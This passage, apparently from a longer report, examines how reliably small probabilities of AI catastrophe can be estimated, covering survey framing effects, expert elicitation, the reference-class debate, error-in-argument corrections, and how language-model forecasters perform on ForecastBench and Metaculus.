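FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates. When they answered in percentages, their median probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey of the same group, FRI asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and gave ten examples, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning. The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower.

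The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so it cannot show which of them lowered the answers. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested separating the two, for instance by giving the same examples as percentages. An FRI employee replied that the effect was probably weaker in the tournament, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could matter. If the format shifted experts' answers by half as many orders of magnitude, it would still change them by a factor of almost 800.

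Other formats have problems too. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes how researchers questioned doctors for a statistical model of oesophageal cancer. They tried three formats:

- The doctors marked probabilities on a line from 0 to 1. They found that the line gave them little to go by, and they seemed to space their marks to look neat.
- They imagined 100 patients with particular characteristics. This was very hard because the disease is rare in the Netherlands.
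- They compared lotteries, which took far too long for a model with several thousand probabilities.

The line and the imagined patients would be even less suitable for rare events. On a 10 cm line, a probability of 1 in 1,000 is a tenth of a millimetre from zero, and the smallest nonzero share of 100 patients is 1%.

### From benchmark scores to probabilities of harm

Researchers can break a harm into steps and ask experts about each one, instead of asking directly for the probability of a catastrophe. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) links each quantity in a model of these steps to a benchmark task that indicates how capable an AI system is. Experts then estimate the quantity at five levels of capability. For example, they might judge that a criminal group has a 5% chance of breaking into a company's network without AI, and an 8% chance with an AI system that can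 solve a certain hacking task.

The experts first make their estimates alone, then discuss them and estimate again, and the researchers combine the second set. Each expert gives a best guess and an interval, and says how confident they are that the interval contains the true value. This procedure comes from the established IDEA protocol, which is designed to reduce overconfidence.

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), experts at a workshop linked performance on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, to a probability in a model of cyberattacks. The paper calls this a preliminary demonstration and suggests repeating it with more participants and longer discussions.

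Like multilevel splitting, the approach turns a tiny probability into a product of larger ones, which people find easier to judge. But the errors also multiply. If experts overestimate each of ten steps by a factor of 1.5, the product is 58 times too high. If errors of that size are independent and equally likely to go either way, the product is typically off by a factor of only 3.6. Discussion may correct some mistakes but may also lead experts to share others. A route to harm that the model leaves out adds nothing to the total, however likely it is.

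The workload is also heavy, since a model with 30 quantities needs 150 estimates from each expert in every round. The mapping also gives the same probability for every AI system that can solve the hardest benchmark task, even if some are far more dangerous than others.

### The reference-class objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI:

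- **Past frequencies.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from accidents among similar drivers, who form a reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but neither shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **A theory.** Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which there is no comparable theory.
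- **A track record.** People might trust a forecaster who has often been right. But skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think the published numbers are probably too high, because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. A government that restricts open AI models must justify the drawbacks to people who disagree, and they say guesses cannot justify them. They set aside reasons why the numbers might be too low because, in their view, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions.

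*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) responds to the general worry about weak evidence with the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. Risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice. The comparison is imperfect, since the engineers had seen damaged seals after earlier flights and nobody has seen AI cause a partial extinction, but it shows that some decisions have to be made before anyone can measure how often an event happens.

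A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that uncertainty weakens arguments against restricting AI as well as arguments for it. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, even though they consider that risk too uncertain to quantify. However, they recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates, which is a reasonable way to use the panels' numbers. The estimates of 3% and 0.4% are too unreliable to support a policy that is worthwhile only at the higher figure, but a policy that is worthwhile at both does not depend on which panel is right.

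Another reader pointed out that the probability of an AI catastrophe is hard to define, a problem that better forecasters would not solve. The probability of an asteroid catastrophe has a clear meaning if nobody intervenes. But AI risk comes from what people do, and companies work on controlling their systems as part of ordinary product development, so there is no obvious "no intervention" case. Two forecasters could therefore give different probabilities only because they assume different safety efforts.

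### Would a track record reveal exaggeration?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates small risks. In their thought experiment, the true probabilities of many events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One forecaster always states the true probability. The other does too, except that she says 1% whenever the true probability is lower. If they forecast different sets of events, reliably identifying the better forecaster takes on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the log score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

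These numbers are so large because the forecasters are equally good on 99% of the events, and chance differences on those events make the gap in the tail hard to detect. An evaluator could look only at forecasts of 1%, which is safe because it selects events by forecast, not by outcome. In the thought experiment, the events that the cautious forecaster puts at 1% happen 0.5% of the time. About 3,400 such forecasts would give a 95% chance of detecting this discrepancy, so roughly 340,000 events would be enough in total.

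Larger exaggerations are easier to detect when there are many similar questions. If a forecaster says 1% for events whose true probability is one in a million, about 300 independent forecasts will almost certainly pass without an event, and the rule of three then rejects the 1% at the 95% confidence level. The reference class remains a problem, because a good record on bank failures or coups would not show that the same person can judge extinction from AI.

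People who dismiss real risks can also look better on a short track record. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) considers a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which takes 50 years on average to occur. Until it occurs, someone who says roughly 0% has a better record than someone who says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that it won't occur in the first ten years. As Narayanan and Kapoor say, the log score's penalty for a forecast of zero is unlimited, but it applies only after the catastrophe.

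They also argue that this penalty encourages uncertain forecasters to report the higher end of their range. But they say in a footnote that the best report is the average of the range, which isn't necessarily an exaggeration.

### When the argument itself is wrong

Very low estimates have a different weakness, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) describe in *Probing the Improbable*. A report that puts a catastrophe at one in a billion gives its probability only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

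P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed, the second term is one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's own estimate. The table shows the total for other estimates under the same assumptions.

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Total probability |
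|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | just over 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1 in a million |

The last row is close to a real case. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the odds of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 1 in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. The chance of an error somewhere in the argument is far larger than that, however good the physics.

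Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often serious work contains mistakes. A study of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them were scrutinised as closely as those in top journals. In a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal, about 11% of the statistical results were flawed. Many of these flaws would not turn a safe conclusion into a dangerous one, so the 11% overstates the chance of a critical error. Even the lower retraction estimate, 0.1%, equals the 1 in 1,000 in the example.

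Ord and colleagues suggest checking an argument in three parts: its background theory, the model that applies the theory to the case, and the calculations. In Jones and colleagues' extrapolation method for AI evaluations, the background theory is extreme value theory, and the model is the straight line through the ten highest scores. The reversed sign in their published formula is a calculation error.

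Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, an error in the argument could just as well mean that the risk is lower than stated. But when the estimate is one in a billion, nearly any other value is higher. For an estimate of 10%, correcting for such errors hardly matters.

A further argument can reduce the problem if it is independent of the first. If each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the second term falls to one in a billion. The reduction is smaller if two evaluations use the same grader. If there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that the grader misses the main kind of failure, the second term cannot fall below one in 10 million.

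The weak point of the formula is P(X | not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument fails, because it is usually a guess and the total is almost proportional to it. If it were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the original example would be just 2 in a billion. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly conclude that any forecast that allows for error in its own model must be a guess, but the guess is still useful for rejecting false precision. A developer who claims a failure rate of one in a trillion implicitly claims near-certainty about the graders, the code and the kinds of failure that exist. The formula, however, gives no reason to think that a catastrophe is likely.

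### Language models as forecasters

Language models can forecast thousands of questions cheaply, so they can build a track record much faster than people. On the 1,367 prediction-market events that Yang and colleagues studied, GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and a calibration error of 0.042, compared with 0.187 and 0.069 for the market's prices. The best-calibrated model, OpenAI's o3, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10% or above 90%. But 76% of the events were about sports, and a single bin for all forecasts below 10% is too wide to test very small probabilities.

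Yang and colleagues also found that calibration stayed stable when they reworded the prompts. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but it does not rule out an effect like the one in FRI's public survey, which concerned a probability far below 1%.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket, without letting them search for news. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192. Always stating the base rate would have scored 0.216, so the models added little information. Newer versions were not significantly better than older ones. A base-rate score of 0.216 implies that the less common answer occurred about 32% of the time, so the questions were not, on average, about rare events. The overall score also does not measure the accuracy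 of forecasts below 5% separately.

Systems that search for information and combine several forecasts do better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes one in which a supervising model reconciles different forecasts of the same event and a statistical correction adjusts the result. The paper reports that the system matched the accuracy of superforecasters on ForecastBench, FRI's benchmark.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for the difference in accuracy was 0.41 for the leading system, from Cassi AI, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

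Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison, but FRI itself says that its statistical adjustment for the gap becomes less reliable over time. FRI plans a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup covers only about four months. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) compares recent tournament results to exhibition matches, although its author works with Preseen, a company that makes AI forecasters. The results are good evidence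 that AI can compete with skilled people on ordinary short-term questions, but a contest ranking does not show whether events the winner forecasts at 1% happen 1% of the time.

### Copying the market

Half of the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, and most entrants see the market price for these questions as it stood ten days before their forecasts are due. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 sets of forecasts with market prices. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 442 sets were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market.

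FRI's baseline models typically scored 68.1 when given the market price and 51.5 without it, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. A model can therefore look like a competent forecaster while relying mostly on other people's judgement, which would not be available for a question that no market covers.

Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. But these are mostly questions that the market had nearly settled, and the overall score barely distinguishes one small probability from another. If an event does not happen, forecasting 1% instead of 0.001% worsens the Brier score by only 0.0001, while Cassi's average lead over the market was 0.022. The superforecasters' record on market questions covers only 57 resolved questions. Even if they had given each one a calibrated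 forecast of 1%, the expected number of events would be only about 0.6.

ForecastBench also uses only yes-or-no questions, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out. It therefore cannot test the forecasts of an event's severity that tail calibration requires.

### Forecasts about AI itself

The questions that matter for AI policy also differ from contest questions in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes several kinds of questions on which AI forecasters remain largely untested. One kind is conditional, such as how a new safety law would change the chance of an accident. FRI tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that the models of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Long-term questions are even harder to test because the answers may not be known for decades.

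AI progress is another weak area. According to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, famous unsolved problems in mathematics, that year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among a series of underestimates. A single miss at 5% is weak evidence of poor calibration, since one in twenty such events should happen. A series of misses in the same direction is more worrying, but some experts see it as one large error, because AI abilities tend to rise together. On that view, the record contains far fewer independent outcomes than questions.

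FRI researchers told Astral Codex Ten that prompting an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress does not correct for this, because the model raises its estimates for all questions about AI instead of adjusting each one to reflect what rapid progress would imply for it.
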